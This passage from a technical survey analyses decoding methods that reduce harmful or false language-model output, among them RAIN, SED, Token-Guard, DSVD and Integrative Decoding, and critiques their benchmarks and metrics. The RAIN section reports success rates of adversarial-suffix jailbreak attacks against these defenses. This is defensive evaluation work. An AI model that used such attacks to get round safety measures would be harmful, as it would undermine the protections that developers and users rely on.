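where $P$ is the probability of generating the step and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two factors. Xie and colleagues used 0.5. A step with a generation probability of 0.6 and a correctness score of 0.3 then contributes 0.42, while a step with 0.3 and 0.9 contributes 0.52, so the less probable step wins.

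The decoder keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called beams. It samples several possible next steps for each and uses the scores to choose which extended solutions to keep. The choice is partly random, which preserves some variety.

With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 72.0% to 80.2%. Using only one of the two factors gave 77.1% or 74.5%, so both helped. With a majority vote over many solutions, the method raised accuracy from 80.4% to 85.5%. A single solution took 27,700 tokens, compared with 300 for ordinary decoding, and the vote took 550,000, compared with 7,400.

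Xie and colleagues also compared the method with majority voting, using the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a similar amount of computation. Their method scored 46.1% on GSM8K, against 41.8% for majority voting, but did slightly worse on two sets of commonsense questions. The correctness scores help explain the difference, because they were clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones in arithmetic but almost the same for both on commonsense questions. One commonsense question was whether the Norse goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The model answered no, reasoning that Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek. This reasoning received a high correctness score, but the expected answer was yes, because Freya was a goddess of both war and love.

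### How RAIN searches

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses self-evaluation mainly to make replies safer. Suppose a user again asks for the home address of the clerk at Astana's city hall. RAIN samples several continuations of the text so far, each a few tokens long. Suppose they include "The address is", with a probability of 0.6, and "I can't share", with 0.3. RAIN takes the more probable one first and prompts the model to judge it.

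RAIN prompts the model to judge whether the assistant's response is harmful by choosing option A or B. Models sometimes favor one letter regardless of what it stands for, so RAIN runs the prompt twice, with "harmless" as option A the first time and option B the second. Each "harmless" counts as +1 and each "harmful" as −1, and the score is the average. If the model chooses A both times, the score is zero, which removes the bias but gives the decoder no information about the text.

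The value $v$ of a continuation is the average score of all the judged texts that begin with it. In an example from *RAIN*, the value of "Robbing is" is the average of the scores for "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense".

To decide where to look next, RAIN picks the continuation $X$ with the highest

$$v(X) + c\,p(X)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(X)}$$

Here $p(X)$ is the continuation's probability, $n(X)$ is how many times the search has visited it, and $N$ is the total number of visits to $X$ and its alternatives. The first term favors continuations that have scored well, and the second favors probable ones that the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$, which Li and colleagues set to 2, balances the two terms.

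If the model judges "The address is" harmful and "I can't share" harmless, the search proceeds as follows:

| Continuation | Probability | Formula before 2nd visit | Formula before 3rd visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The address is" | 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| "I can't share" | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.42 |

The second and third visits both go to "I can't share", and the third explores what could follow it. At the end of a branch, RAIN judges the text, updates the values along the path, samples new continuations to extend the branch, and returns to the starting point. The search stops when the most visited first continuation has a high enough value, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. RAIN then adds that continuation to the reply, without showing the user the abandoned branches, and starts a new search from there.

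RAIN also needs fewer evaluations because it shares scores between similar continuations. If "To rob a bank" scores −1, then "To rob" gets a value of −1 because the longer text begins with it. "For robbing" also loses value because its meaning is close to "To rob". (With a similarity of 0.5, the paper's example lowers the value of "For robbing" from 0 to −0.5, but its formula would lower it to −1 and count this as half a visit.) RAIN measures similarity with Sentence-BERT, a ready-made model that represents the meaning of sentences as numbers, so it requires no training but does run a second model.

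### Harmlessness and truthfulness

The main test used sensitive questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. Li and colleagues compared RAIN with ordinary decoding and with best-of-N sampling, where the model generated 500 replies and chose among them by self-evaluation. They also measured how often the model's judgements of harm agreed with GPT-4's.

| Model | Harmless, ordinary decoding | Harmless, best of 500 | Harmless, RAIN | Accuracy of self-evaluation |
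|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

RAIN did not make LLaMA 30B less helpful, but it slightly reduced the helpfulness of smaller models. It had no effect on the harmlessness of GPT-Neo, an older model family tested at sizes up to 2.7 billion parameters. Ten human raters checked replies from LLaMA-2 13B and found 96.6% harmless with RAIN and 89.5% without it. GPT-4 rated 98.3% and 91.1% harmless, so the improvement did not depend on using an automatic judge.

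These are historical results on base models without safety training. Vicuna, a chat model of the time, already gave almost all harmless replies to such questions, so Li and colleagues tested it instead on harmful requests followed by strings of characters optimized to make the model comply. RAIN reduced the success rate of these attacks from 94% to 19% on the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna, but only from 86% to 72% on the 7-billion-parameter version.

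Other researchers later found that RAIN gave weaker protection against some attacks. *DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on chat versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna with 7 or 8 billion parameters. An attack that adapts its prompts to the target model succeeded against Llama 3 in 93% of cases without a defense and 92% with RAIN. RAIN reduced the success rate of another attack from 61% to 25%. *DIESEL* presents a competing method, but its results fit the RAIN developers' own tests, in which RAIN did worst on small models.

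To improve truthfulness, Li and colleagues changed the prompt so that the model judged whether its answer was truthful. They tested the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-chat on TruthfulQA, using two fine-tuned GPT-3 models as judges. The share of truthful answers rose from 69.2% to 74.1%, and the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 68.5% to 72.8%. The share of informative answers stayed just under 99%, so a change in how often the model declined to answer cannot explain these gains, as it could for some of DoLa's results.

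Two of the published answers show that RAIN's corrections were uneven. When asked whether all mammals are vertebrates, the model with ordinary decoding generated the false claim that the platypus and the echidna have no backbone. With RAIN, it correctly answered yes. When asked about the effects of a circle of salt, the model with ordinary decoding described protection from "negative energies". With RAIN, it correctly answered that salt has no magical properties, but added the false claim that salt can't be used to make circles or other shapes.

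### Weak judges and repeated judgements

Self-evaluation accuracy varied greatly with model size. It was about 60% for both 13-billion-parameter models, 84% for LLaMA 65B and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% expected from random guessing, but that is the right baseline only if half the test replies were harmful. If 82% were harmless, as in LLaMA 30B's ordinary output, a judge that always answered "harmless" would be right 82% of the time, slightly more often than LLaMA 30B was.

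It is also surprising that RAIN improved the 7-billion-parameter models, since their judgements were right only 52% of the time. One likely reason is that RAIN averages many judgements of related texts, which cancels some random errors. Averaging can't cancel a consistent error, such as always approving a certain kind of harmful reply.

This may also explain why 500 complete samples helped so little. Li and colleagues blame the immense number of possible replies, which makes random search inefficient. But almost two-thirds of LLaMA 7B's ordinary replies were harmless, so for many questions a set of 500 must have contained a good one, and the model probably failed to identify it. With two questions per reply, the score can only be −1, 0 or +1, so many replies will tie for the top score, and with a weak judge some of those will be harmful.

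Tree search is not always the better choice. *RAIN* compares its tree search with a method that takes 500 times as long as ordinary decoding, while RAIN takes about four times as long. *Saffron-1* (2025) compares methods using equal compute, with a trained reward model as the scorer. At one budget, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N sampling, 70% against beam search and 80% against a tree search. Searches need a score for every partial reply they consider, while best-of-N needs only one for each finished reply, so it can generate more replies with the same compute. The two results don't contradict each other, because the scorers and tests were different, but they suggest that the advantage of searching depends on how much compute each evaluation takes.

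### Why harm may be easier to judge than truth

A model can often recognize harm from the text alone. For example, it can object to a reply that gives out a clerk's home address whether or not the address is correct. But to reject "Almaty" as the capital of Kazakhstan, it needs the information that the capital is Astana, and it may have made the error because it lacks that information. If the model has wrongly learned that Almaty is the capital, it will approve the draft, giving RAIN no reason to abandon it.

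DIESEL provides some indirect evidence for this difference. It lowers the probability of tokens that bring a reply closer in meaning to a list of unwanted subjects, such as "violence and violent crimes". This comparison made replies safer, but a false sentence about a capital city has the same subject as a true one. Ganon and colleagues expect the method to struggle with misinformation because detecting it often requires outside fact-checking.

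However, a model can sometimes judge truth, because recognizing a fact can be easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. During training, the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it in answer to a question. Self-evaluation could be useful at that stage, when a model might approve "Astana" but still tend to write "Almaty". With too little training on a fact, the models could neither produce nor confirm it.

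Davidson and colleagues then changed some of the facts and continued training. The models began to produce the new answers, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new and the old. A judge with this fault might approve Almaty, Nur-Sultan and Astana alike, so its scores could not rank them.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that most models gained nothing from filtering their own answers on tasks that mainly involved retrieving information. Small models didn't gain on math problems either, although they solved some. These findings fit RAIN's poor results with small models and the weak scores that Xie and colleagues found for commonsense questions.

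Harm can also be hard to judge. A home address and an office address can look identical, and whether advice about medicines is dangerous depends on facts about the medicines. We can't tell from the results in *RAIN* how much judging harm differs from judging truth, because its two main gains come from different models and its accuracy figures for self-evaluation cover only harm.

### The cost of repeated self-evaluation

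RAIN took 4.4 times as long as ordinary decoding with LLaMA 30B, 4.0 times with LLaMA 65B and 3.8 times with LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues note that the overhead shrinks as models become safer, presumably because the search finds an acceptable continuation sooner. But when Ganon and colleagues measured it, RAIN took 20 times as long as ordinary decoding with Llama 3, 9 times with Mistral and 23 times with Vicuna.

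They suspect the difference arises because chat models write longer replies. Length alone should not change the ratio much, since ordinary decoding also takes longer for a long reply, but it could matter because every evaluation processes the whole reply so far. Model size may also be a cause, because a small model that judges poorly may rarely give scores high enough to end the search early. In either case, a fourfold slowdown is not a safe estimate for a new model.

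One way to save time is to evaluate only where the model is uncertain. Luo, Han and colleagues (2024), in *SED*, introduced self-evaluation decoding, which uses ordinary decoding until it reaches what they call a chaotic point. This is a position where the second most probable token is almost as probable as the first, or where no token is very probable. The decoder then completes the answer once for each of the top few tokens, asks the model how likely each answer is to be correct, and gives each token the score

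$$s = \alpha\, p_{\text{eval}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{gen}}$$

where $p_{\text{eval}}$ is the estimated probability that the answer is correct and $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the token's own probability. In the first example about Kazakhstan, Almaty had a probability of 43% and Astana 35%. The ratio is 0.81, above the threshold of 0.75 in an example from *SED*, so the decoder would stop to evaluate. If the model gave the answer with Almaty a 40% chance of being correct and the one with Astana 70%, the scores with $\alpha$ at 0.8 would be 0.41 and 0.63, and Astana would win.

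Self-evaluation decoding raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model over greedy decoding from 31.2% to 41.5% on XieZhi, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and from 37.2% to 42.1% on GSM8K. But Luo and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on answers labelled correct or incorrect to make it a better evaluator. This puts the method in T3, Huang's grade for methods that update the language model. The comparison is still fair because greedy decoding used the same fine-tuned model.

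Luo and colleagues also replaced the model's evaluations with those of stronger models. When the decoder followed the evaluations alone, accuracy on XieZhi was 38.0% with Llama 2 as its own judge and 62.0% with Yi-34B-chat, a larger model, as the judge. The quality of the judge was therefore the main limit. However, Yi scored 66.5% when it answered the questions itself, so anyone who can run Yi would do better to ask it directly.

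*CARE* (2025) describes a decoder that rewinds only when it detects unsafe text, then has the model reflect on the problem before continuing. Safe replies therefore don't require a search. Li and colleagues suggest moving the extra computation from decoding to training, by using RAIN to generate examples and fine-tuning the model on them.

Phase-wise self-reward decoding, a method for models that describe images, is similar but trains a separate judge. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) began with self-evaluation, asking the model whether each phrase of a description matched the image. They considered repeated questions "too slow" to use during decoding, so they collected the answers in advance and used them to train a small reward model based on CLIP, an existing model that measures how well a text fits an image.

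Training took 7.5 hours on eight consumer graphics cards, with about 440,000 examples and no human labels. In a check of 3,407 examples, the model's own labels agreed with a reference tool 87% of the time, so the reward model learned from some wrong judgements. On one benchmark, the method cut the rate at which LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned objects that were not in the image from 7.8% to 3.9%. The method saved computation but required training a reward model, and decoding was still slow. At the strictest setting, it took four times as long as M3ID, a contrastive method for the same kind of model.

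## Scoring each token from the model's internal states: Token-Guard

RAIN scores a draft by asking the model about it in words, while *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) computes scores from the model's internal states (also called hidden states). The decoder first scores each candidate token. It then groups accepted tokens into segments and repairs weak segments. Finally, it checks the whole answer, which it may regenerate or replace with "cannot answer".

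Zhu and colleagues argue for checking individual tokens because errors compound, so correcting a wrong name at the end means discarding more text than correcting it immediately. They also argue that a token's probability alone is a poor measure of risk because it leaves out how well the token fits the meaning of the surrounding text. This makes sense for their main task, answering questions from a supplied passage, where an answer that departs from the passage is probably unsupported.

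### The token score

At each step, the model proposes several candidate tokens. Token-Guard takes each candidate's hidden state $h_i$ from the second-to-last layer and compares it with $\bar h$, the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far. (For the first token, it uses the average over the prompt.) The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The score of candidate $a_i$ is

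$$F(a_i) = 0.6\,\cos(h_i, \bar h) + 0.4\,P(a_i)$$

where $P$ is the token's probability. A candidate passes if it scores at least 0.4. Confusingly, the paper calls $F$ a "hallucination score", although a higher score is better.

The table applies the formula to three of the candidates from the first example about Kazakhstan's capital, with invented similarities.

| Candidate | Similarity | Probability | Score |
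|---|---|---|---|
| Almaty (false) | 0.80 | 43% | 0.48 + 0.17 = 0.65 |
| Astana (true) | 0.80 | 35% | 0.48 + 0.14 = 0.62 |
| Bishkek (false) | 0.75 | 6% | 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47 |

All three pass. An unrelated word such as "piano", with a similarity of 0.2 and almost no probability, would score 0.12 and fail. Almaty scores higher than Astana because it is more probable and just as close to the topic. Astana would need a similarity more than 0.05 higher to outscore Almaty, and there is no obvious reason why the correct city should be closer to the average of "The capital of Kazakhstan is". Any token with a similarity of at least 0.67 passes, however improbable it is.

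The paper does not make clear which passing token the decoder then chooses. The printed rule is

$$a^* = \arg\max_i \mathbf{1}\{F(a_i) \geq 0.4\}$$

The expression after "arg max" equals 1 for every token that passes and 0 for every other, so the three cities tie. Breaking the tie by highest score or by highest probability gives Almaty, the same answer as greedy decoding. A random draw among the passing tokens would sometimes give Astana or Bishkek.

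Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that the token check reduces hallucination, but the proof is for a different rule from the one their method uses. In the proof, $F$ is the likelihood that a token is false, and a high $F$ lowers the token's chance of selection, whereas in the method a high $F$ counts in the token's favor. They also assume in the proof that the score measures falsity, which itself needs evidence.

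### Repairing segments and checking the answer

Consecutive accepted tokens form a segment, whose score is a weighted sum of three parts. The weighted average of the token scores counts for 50%. Consistency, which is higher when the hidden state changes little from one token to the next, counts for 30%. Alignment, the cosine similarity between the segment and the prompt (including any passage), counts for 20%. A segment about Almaty with an average token score of 0.65, a consistency of 0.9 and an alignment of 0.8 would score 0.755.

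Token-Guard accepts segments that score at least 0.75, so this one would pass, and discards those below 0.55. For segments that score in between, it finds the lowest-scoring token and has the model rewrite that token and its two neighbors, up to three times. It leaves later segments unchanged, which saves computation but can create new errors. For example, if the repair changes "Almaty" to "Astana", a later segment that calls the city the country's largest becomes false.

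For the final check, the decoder assembles segments into candidate answers and computes two scores for each. Logical coherence, $l$, measures the similarity between neighboring segments. Factual consistency, $f$, is a weighted average of the segment scores. The combined score

$$\frac{f\,l}{f + l - f\,l}$$

must reach 0.7. This is stricter than it looks, since two scores of 0.8 give only 0.67. If an answer fails, the decoder adjusts the segment thresholds and tries again. It returns "cannot answer" after two failed rounds, or when $f$ and $l$ are both below 0.5.

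The printed formula for $f$ must contain an error. It divides by the number of segments even though the weights already add up to 1, so an answer with two or more segments could never score above 0.5 on factual consistency and would always fail. Anyone reproducing the method would have to check the published code.

The weights in $f$ also make it unclear whether Token-Guard relies only on the model's internal states. They include a "knowledge-verification score" that compares each segment with "relevant knowledge sources", but the paper doesn't specify the sources or how the comparison works. Zhu and colleagues write that the method needs no retrieval or external corpus, so the source may be the supplied passage. If so, it is unclear what the score would use when a question comes without a passage. The score has limited influence because it only changes how much each segment counts relative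 to the others, and it cancels out if it is the same for every segment. A fully internal version is therefore possible, but the paper doesn't establish that the tested version was one.

### Results

Zhu and colleagues tested Token-Guard on seven data sets, most of which supply a passage with each question. The subjects include company finances, COVID-19 research, other biomedical studies, history and American football. The main measure was F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the seven sets, along with the share of answers that matched the reference exactly.

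| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: F1 | Exact match | Qwen3-8B: F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.29 | 15% | 44.25 | 22% |
| Chain of thought | 34.63 | 18% | 45.10 | 23% |
| Tree of thought | 33.33 | 15% | 45.12 | 21% |
| Guided decoding | 34.73 | 16% | 45.79 | 26% |
| Token-Guard | 51.03 | 29% | 53.98 | 35% |

Chain of thought has the model reason step by step, and tree of thought has it explore several lines of reasoning. Guided decoding is the beam search by Xie and colleagues in which the model scores each step. Token-Guard had the highest average score with both models, but its gain over the base model was larger with Llama (22.7 points) than with Qwen (9.7 points).

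A separate comparison included Self-RAG, which retrieves documents and has the model criticize its own text. The paper reports an average F1 of 51.78 for Self-RAG, which would put it ahead of Token-Guard, but its seven scores in the same table average 49.07. Token-Guard did better on four of the seven datasets.

The results were less consistent with other model sizes. On RAGTruth, a collection with long passages, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 15.66 with Token-Guard and 32.70 with chain of thought. With a 13-billion-parameter model, Token-Guard scored slightly higher than the other methods.

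Token-Guard took an average of 113 seconds per question, about the same as guided decoding (119 seconds) but almost 12 times as long as chain of thought. It generated about 12,100 tokens per question, compared with 777 for chain of thought. On the COVID-19 questions, it took five minutes per question.

The method has no trained parts, but Zhu and colleagues chose its settings by searching over labelled training data, which is calibration by Huang's definition. The row for the chosen settings has the same F1 (51.03) and time (113.29 seconds) as the main result, so either the search used the test questions or the row is a copy of the main result. Any advantage from using the test questions was probably modest, since they rejected settings that scored as high as 57.34 because those took longer.

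### What F1 counts

F1 is calculated as

$$\text{F1} = 100 \times \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in answer} + \text{words in reference}}$$

It can give a false answer a much higher score than a true one:

| Reference | Answer | Correct? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astana | Astana | Yes | 100 |
| Astana | The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana | Yes | 29 |
| The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana | The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty | No | 83 |

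A model that answers "Astana" instead of writing a full sentence gains 71 points without becoming more accurate. This matters because Token-Guard's prompts control the answer format. The prompt for financial questions requires the same format as the reference answers, and the one for biomedical questions specifies "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" followed by a single sentence.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of each component by removing it, using Llama and two of the data sets:

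| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Full Token-Guard | 56.23 |
| Without global iteration | 52.05 |
| Without segment scoring | 49.65 |
| Without the prompt | 43.87 |
| Without token scoring | 37.31 |

The base model averaged 29.46 on the same two sets, so removing the prompt erased almost half of Token-Guard's lead. Some of that loss may reflect real errors, because the prompt also tells the model to rely on the passage. Removing token scoring lowered F1 even more, which is the best evidence that the score is useful. But because F1 measures word overlap, the benefit could come from fewer false statements or from wording closer to the reference answers.

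F1 misjudges some individual answers. One question asks how many yards the football player Frank Gore scored in the first half, and the reference answer is "61". Token-Guard found the right number but received only 66.67, the score for a two-word answer such as "61 yards". The base model replied that the passage didn't contain enough information and received 0, as did methods that wrongly answered 148. On another question, Token-Guard correctly named a genus of moth but was marked wrong because the reference gave the family. F1 also gives no credit for a justified "cannot answer", and the paper doesn't report how often Token-Guard declined to answer.

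In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues attribute the near-zero exact-match scores on two of the sets to long reference answers, which even a correct reply will rarely match word for word. This explanation is fair, but F1 has a milder form of the same problem.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested a related measure, ROUGE-L, which counts words shared in the same order. Three people marked each of 200 answers from a Mistral model as correct or not. Agreement with their marks was 0.14 for ROUGE-L and 0.72 for a judge model. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two measures disagreed, so ROUGE-L would do better on ordinary answers. The gap is still large enough that a judge model would have been a better choice for evaluating Token-Guard, though such results can depend on the choice of judge.

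One of Token-Guard's tests does not score answers by word overlap. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions without passages, Token-Guard raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 62.3% to 69.4%. This gain is better evidence of improved factuality than the much larger gains in F1. Zhu and colleagues compare the 7.1-point gain with 4.0 for DoLa, but DoLa started from 60.1%, so the conditions were not identical.

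### Similarity is a weak guide to truth

A token can be on topic and probable but still false. In one of the paper's error cases, a passage lists the religions of Greater Manchester, with Buddhists at 0.2% of the population and Sikhs at 0.1%. Asked for the least prominent religion, Token-Guard answered "Buddhist" instead of "Sikh". Both words fit the passage equally well, and choosing between them requires comparing two numbers, which can't be done by measuring similarity.

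*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also tested whether similarity can detect false answers, but it used embedding models, which represent meaning as numbers, instead of hidden states. For pairs of one correct and one false answer, it checked which was closer to the question. On HaluEval, one of Token-Guard's data sets, the correct answer was closer in 88% to 97% of pairs, depending on the embedding model. When people wrote the false answers, this fell to between 69% and 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. HaluEval's false answers were easier to detect because they were unusually far in meaning from the correct ones.

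Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, set a harder task by using one threshold for all answers. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of the false answers, a score combining several measures of similarity and support also flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval and 88% of those in RAGTruth. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the HaluEval answers, caught 67% of the false ones and flagged 7% of the faithful ones. Embeddings would have flagged about 78% of the faithful answers at a threshold that caught the same share of false ones.

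These two results are compatible, because picking the better of two answers to the same question is easier than finding a threshold that works for every question. Token-Guard's cutoff of 0.4 has to work for every question. The model's hidden states may contain more information about truth than embeddings do, since they also reflect what the model has computed about the question. But similarity to an average does not separate that information from everything else in the hidden state, such as topic and grammar.

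### Training a detector instead

Dynamic self-verify decoding (*DSVD*) uses labelled examples to learn which patterns in the hidden states accompany errors. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first had each model answer questions with known answers about people, places and things. They then located the error in each wrong answer by calculating how probable the reference answer was as the continuation at every position. In one example, a model places Fullers Bridge in New Zealand instead of Australia. "Australia" is most probable right after "located in", so the next token, "New", gets the error label.

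The detector consists of a small neural network for each layer, and it averages their outputs to estimate the probability that a token is a hallucination. During decoding, it runs alongside the model. If the estimate exceeds 50% for any of the last 10 tokens, the decoder goes back 10 tokens and generates five alternatives of 20 tokens each. It keeps the one with the highest

$$\sum_i \big[\log p_i - 0.1 \log z_i\big]$$

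where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $z_i$ is the detector's estimate that it is a hallucination. If the alternatives were just "Almaty" and "Astana", with probabilities of 43% and 35% and hallucination estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, their scores would be −0.83 and −0.82. Astana would win narrowly.

Going back makes sense because errors are easier to detect after the model has written them. Guo and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of Vicuna-7B to predict whether its answers to science questions were correct. A classifier ranked a right answer above a wrong one 65% of the time when it had only the question and 87% of the time when it also had the answer. A single token may also contain too little information to judge, since "New" could begin many place names.

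Guo and colleagues measured truthfulness with judge models instead of word overlap. On TruthfulQA, DSVD raised Llama-2-7B-chat's share of truthful answers from 36.9% to 56.3%. Informativeness barely changed, from 86.2% to 85.9%, so more frequent refusals can't explain the gain. Newer models benefited much less. Truthfulness rose from 61.8% to 64.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and fell from 86.3% to 85.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

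The detector was essential to these gains, more for deciding when to go back than for choosing among the alternatives. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with a rule that goes back whenever the top two tokens have similar probabilities, Llama 2's joint score for truth and informativeness fell from 48.4% to 29.2%, below the 31.9% of ordinary decoding. Removing only the penalty from the ranking formula lowered the score to 47.6%.

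DSVD also adds little time to decoding. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it increased the time per token by about 5% when it never went back and 20% when it went back 10 times. Self-Refine, which has the model write a critique of its answer and then revise it, took more than five times as long as ordinary decoding.

This comes close to using a reward model, because the detector is trained to score text and helps rank alternatives. In Huang's scheme, it belongs in T2. The detector is much smaller than a typical reward model and reads the language model's own hidden states. It learns from reference answers instead of human preferences, so developers don't have to collect human comparisons, but they need questions with known answers and a new detector for each language model.

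The training labels also have a weakness, because they depend on word overlap. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was above 0.8, and as wrong if it was below 0.2. Taken literally, this rule labels a correct ten-word sentence as wrong when the reference is a single word, because the sentence scores only 0.18. The detector may therefore have learned partly to recognize long answers. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answer length alone could match or outperform some sophisticated hallucination detectors. DSVD's gains on TruthfulQA suggest the detector learned more than length, but cleaner labels might improve it.

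A trained detector may also fail to transfer to other models. *LettucePrevent* (2026) describes another trained detector, which checks tokens as a model generates answers from retrieved documents. It reduced hallucinations significantly only in the model that splits text into tokens the same way as Llama 3.1, where they fell by 26.6%. A simpler detector that checks numbers by pattern matching reduced numerical hallucinations by more than 60% in every model tested.

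## Combining several sampled answers: Integrative Decoding

Token-Guard and DSVD check a single answer for errors as the model generates it. Integrative Decoding instead samples several answers to the same question and uses their agreement to generate one new answer. Facts that the model has learned well usually appear in every sample, while invented details tend to vary.

### Voting on short answers

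The simplest way to use agreement is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced for problems with a short final answer. The model solves the problem several times with sampling. The decoder then ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

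Here $a_i$ is the final answer of sample $i$, and the sum counts the votes for $a$. With PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a vote over 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by its solution's length-adjusted probability made almost no difference (74.1%), but weighting by the unadjusted probability gave only 59.9%.

Voting can beat greedy decoding because different solutions can lead to the same answer. In the earlier problem about Grace and Alex, whose combined weight is 623 pounds, suppose the most probable solution has a probability of 10% and gives 627, while five others have 8% each and give 623. Greedy decoding may well produce the first solution, but samples will give 623 four times as often as 627.

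The vote fails when the most common answer is wrong. In the first example about Kazakhstan's capital, each sample had a 43% chance of being "Almaty" and a 35% chance of being "Astana", so adding samples makes "Almaty" more likely to win. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) describes the simple case where each sample is either right or wrong. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote over 11 samples is right 75% of the time, and a vote over 41 samples about 90% of the time. If each sample has a 40% chance, the vote is right 25% and 10% of the time, respectively.

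Average accuracy can therefore rise even when accuracy on many questions falls. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting over 64 samples on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, but the chance of a right answer fell on 56.6% of the questions. Large gains on a few questions outweighed smaller losses on most. Newer models also have less to gain from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that their accuracy levels off after a few samples and sometimes falls with many.

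Voting also requires answers that a program can match. Two solutions that end in "623" count as two votes for the same answer, but two biographies of one person will almost never be identical, even if they agree on every fact, so each would get a single vote. Wang and colleagues suggested that voting could extend to open-ended text if there were a good measure of whether two answers agree.

### One new answer from several samples

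Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, avoid comparing whole answers and combine predictions of the next token instead. The model first samples $k$ answers, $r_1$ to $r_k$. The decoder then builds $k$ inputs, each consisting of the prompt, one sampled answer, and the prompt again with an instruction to answer it afresh. The model processes these copies together, and the decoder chooses the token with the highest total log-probability:

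$$\hat y_t = \arg\max_{y_t} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(y_t \mid x, r_j, x, y_{<t})$$

It adds this token to every copy, so they all continue from the same text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Abai Kunanbaiuly, a Kazakh poet born in 1845. Two of three samples give the correct year, and the third gives 1854. The new answer has reached "Abai was born in", and the copies make these invented predictions, with each year treated as one token:

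| Next token | Copy 1 (sample has 1845) | Copy 2 (sample has 1845) | Copy 3 (sample has 1854) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.140 |
| 1854 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.014 |

Adding log-probabilities ranks tokens in the same order as multiplying probabilities, so "1845" ranks first, with a product ten times that of the alternative. The decoder appends "1845" to all three copies, including the third. The samples can word the fact differently because every copy has to continue the same sentence.

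Multiplying the probabilities can give a different result from a majority vote. If the third copy had given 1845 a probability of 0.01 and 1854 a probability of 0.95, the products would have been 0.0056 and 0.019. The method would have selected 1854, the wrong year, even though two of the three copies gave 1845 a higher probability. Averaging the probabilities would still have selected 1845.

The method assumes that a model with an earlier answer in its input will tend to agree with that answer while keeping the new text coherent. Cheng and colleagues checked this on short biographies by measuring how well the final answer agreed with eight samples. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Integrative Decoding scored 0.68 and an ordinary sample scored 0.63. They also note that the method is a kind of opposite of contrastive decoding, because it adds predictions instead of subtracting one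 from another. Like contrastive decoding, it is only practical for developers who run the model themselves, while ordinary voting also works through an API.

### Gains on short and long answers

Cheng and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models on three kinds of text. TruthfulQA required answers of one or two sentences. Biographies required five achievements of a computer scientist, which GPT-4 checked against information from Wikipedia. LongFact required detailed descriptions, often more than a thousand tokens long. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of stated facts that are true, with recall, here the number of true facts divided by 128. The table compares greedy decoding with Integrative Decoding.

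| Model | TruthfulQA, truthful | Biographies, accuracy | LongFact, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.7% → 55.9% | 16.2% → 17.3% | 80.5 → 82.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4% → 63.4% | 26.6% → 42.0% | 78.8 → 83.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.9% → 78.8% | 18.6% → 22.6% | 72.2 → 77.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.3% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 35.5% | 69.1 → 74.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1% → 77.1% | 37.2% → 52.4% | 71.9 → 80.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 58.5% → 65.1% | 28.7% → 36.2% | 72.5 → 75.9 |

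Integrative Decoding improved every score. At least 99% of its TruthfulQA answers were informative, so more frequent refusals can't explain the gains on that benchmark. DoLa, tested on the same models, never raised truthfulness by more than 0.7 points.

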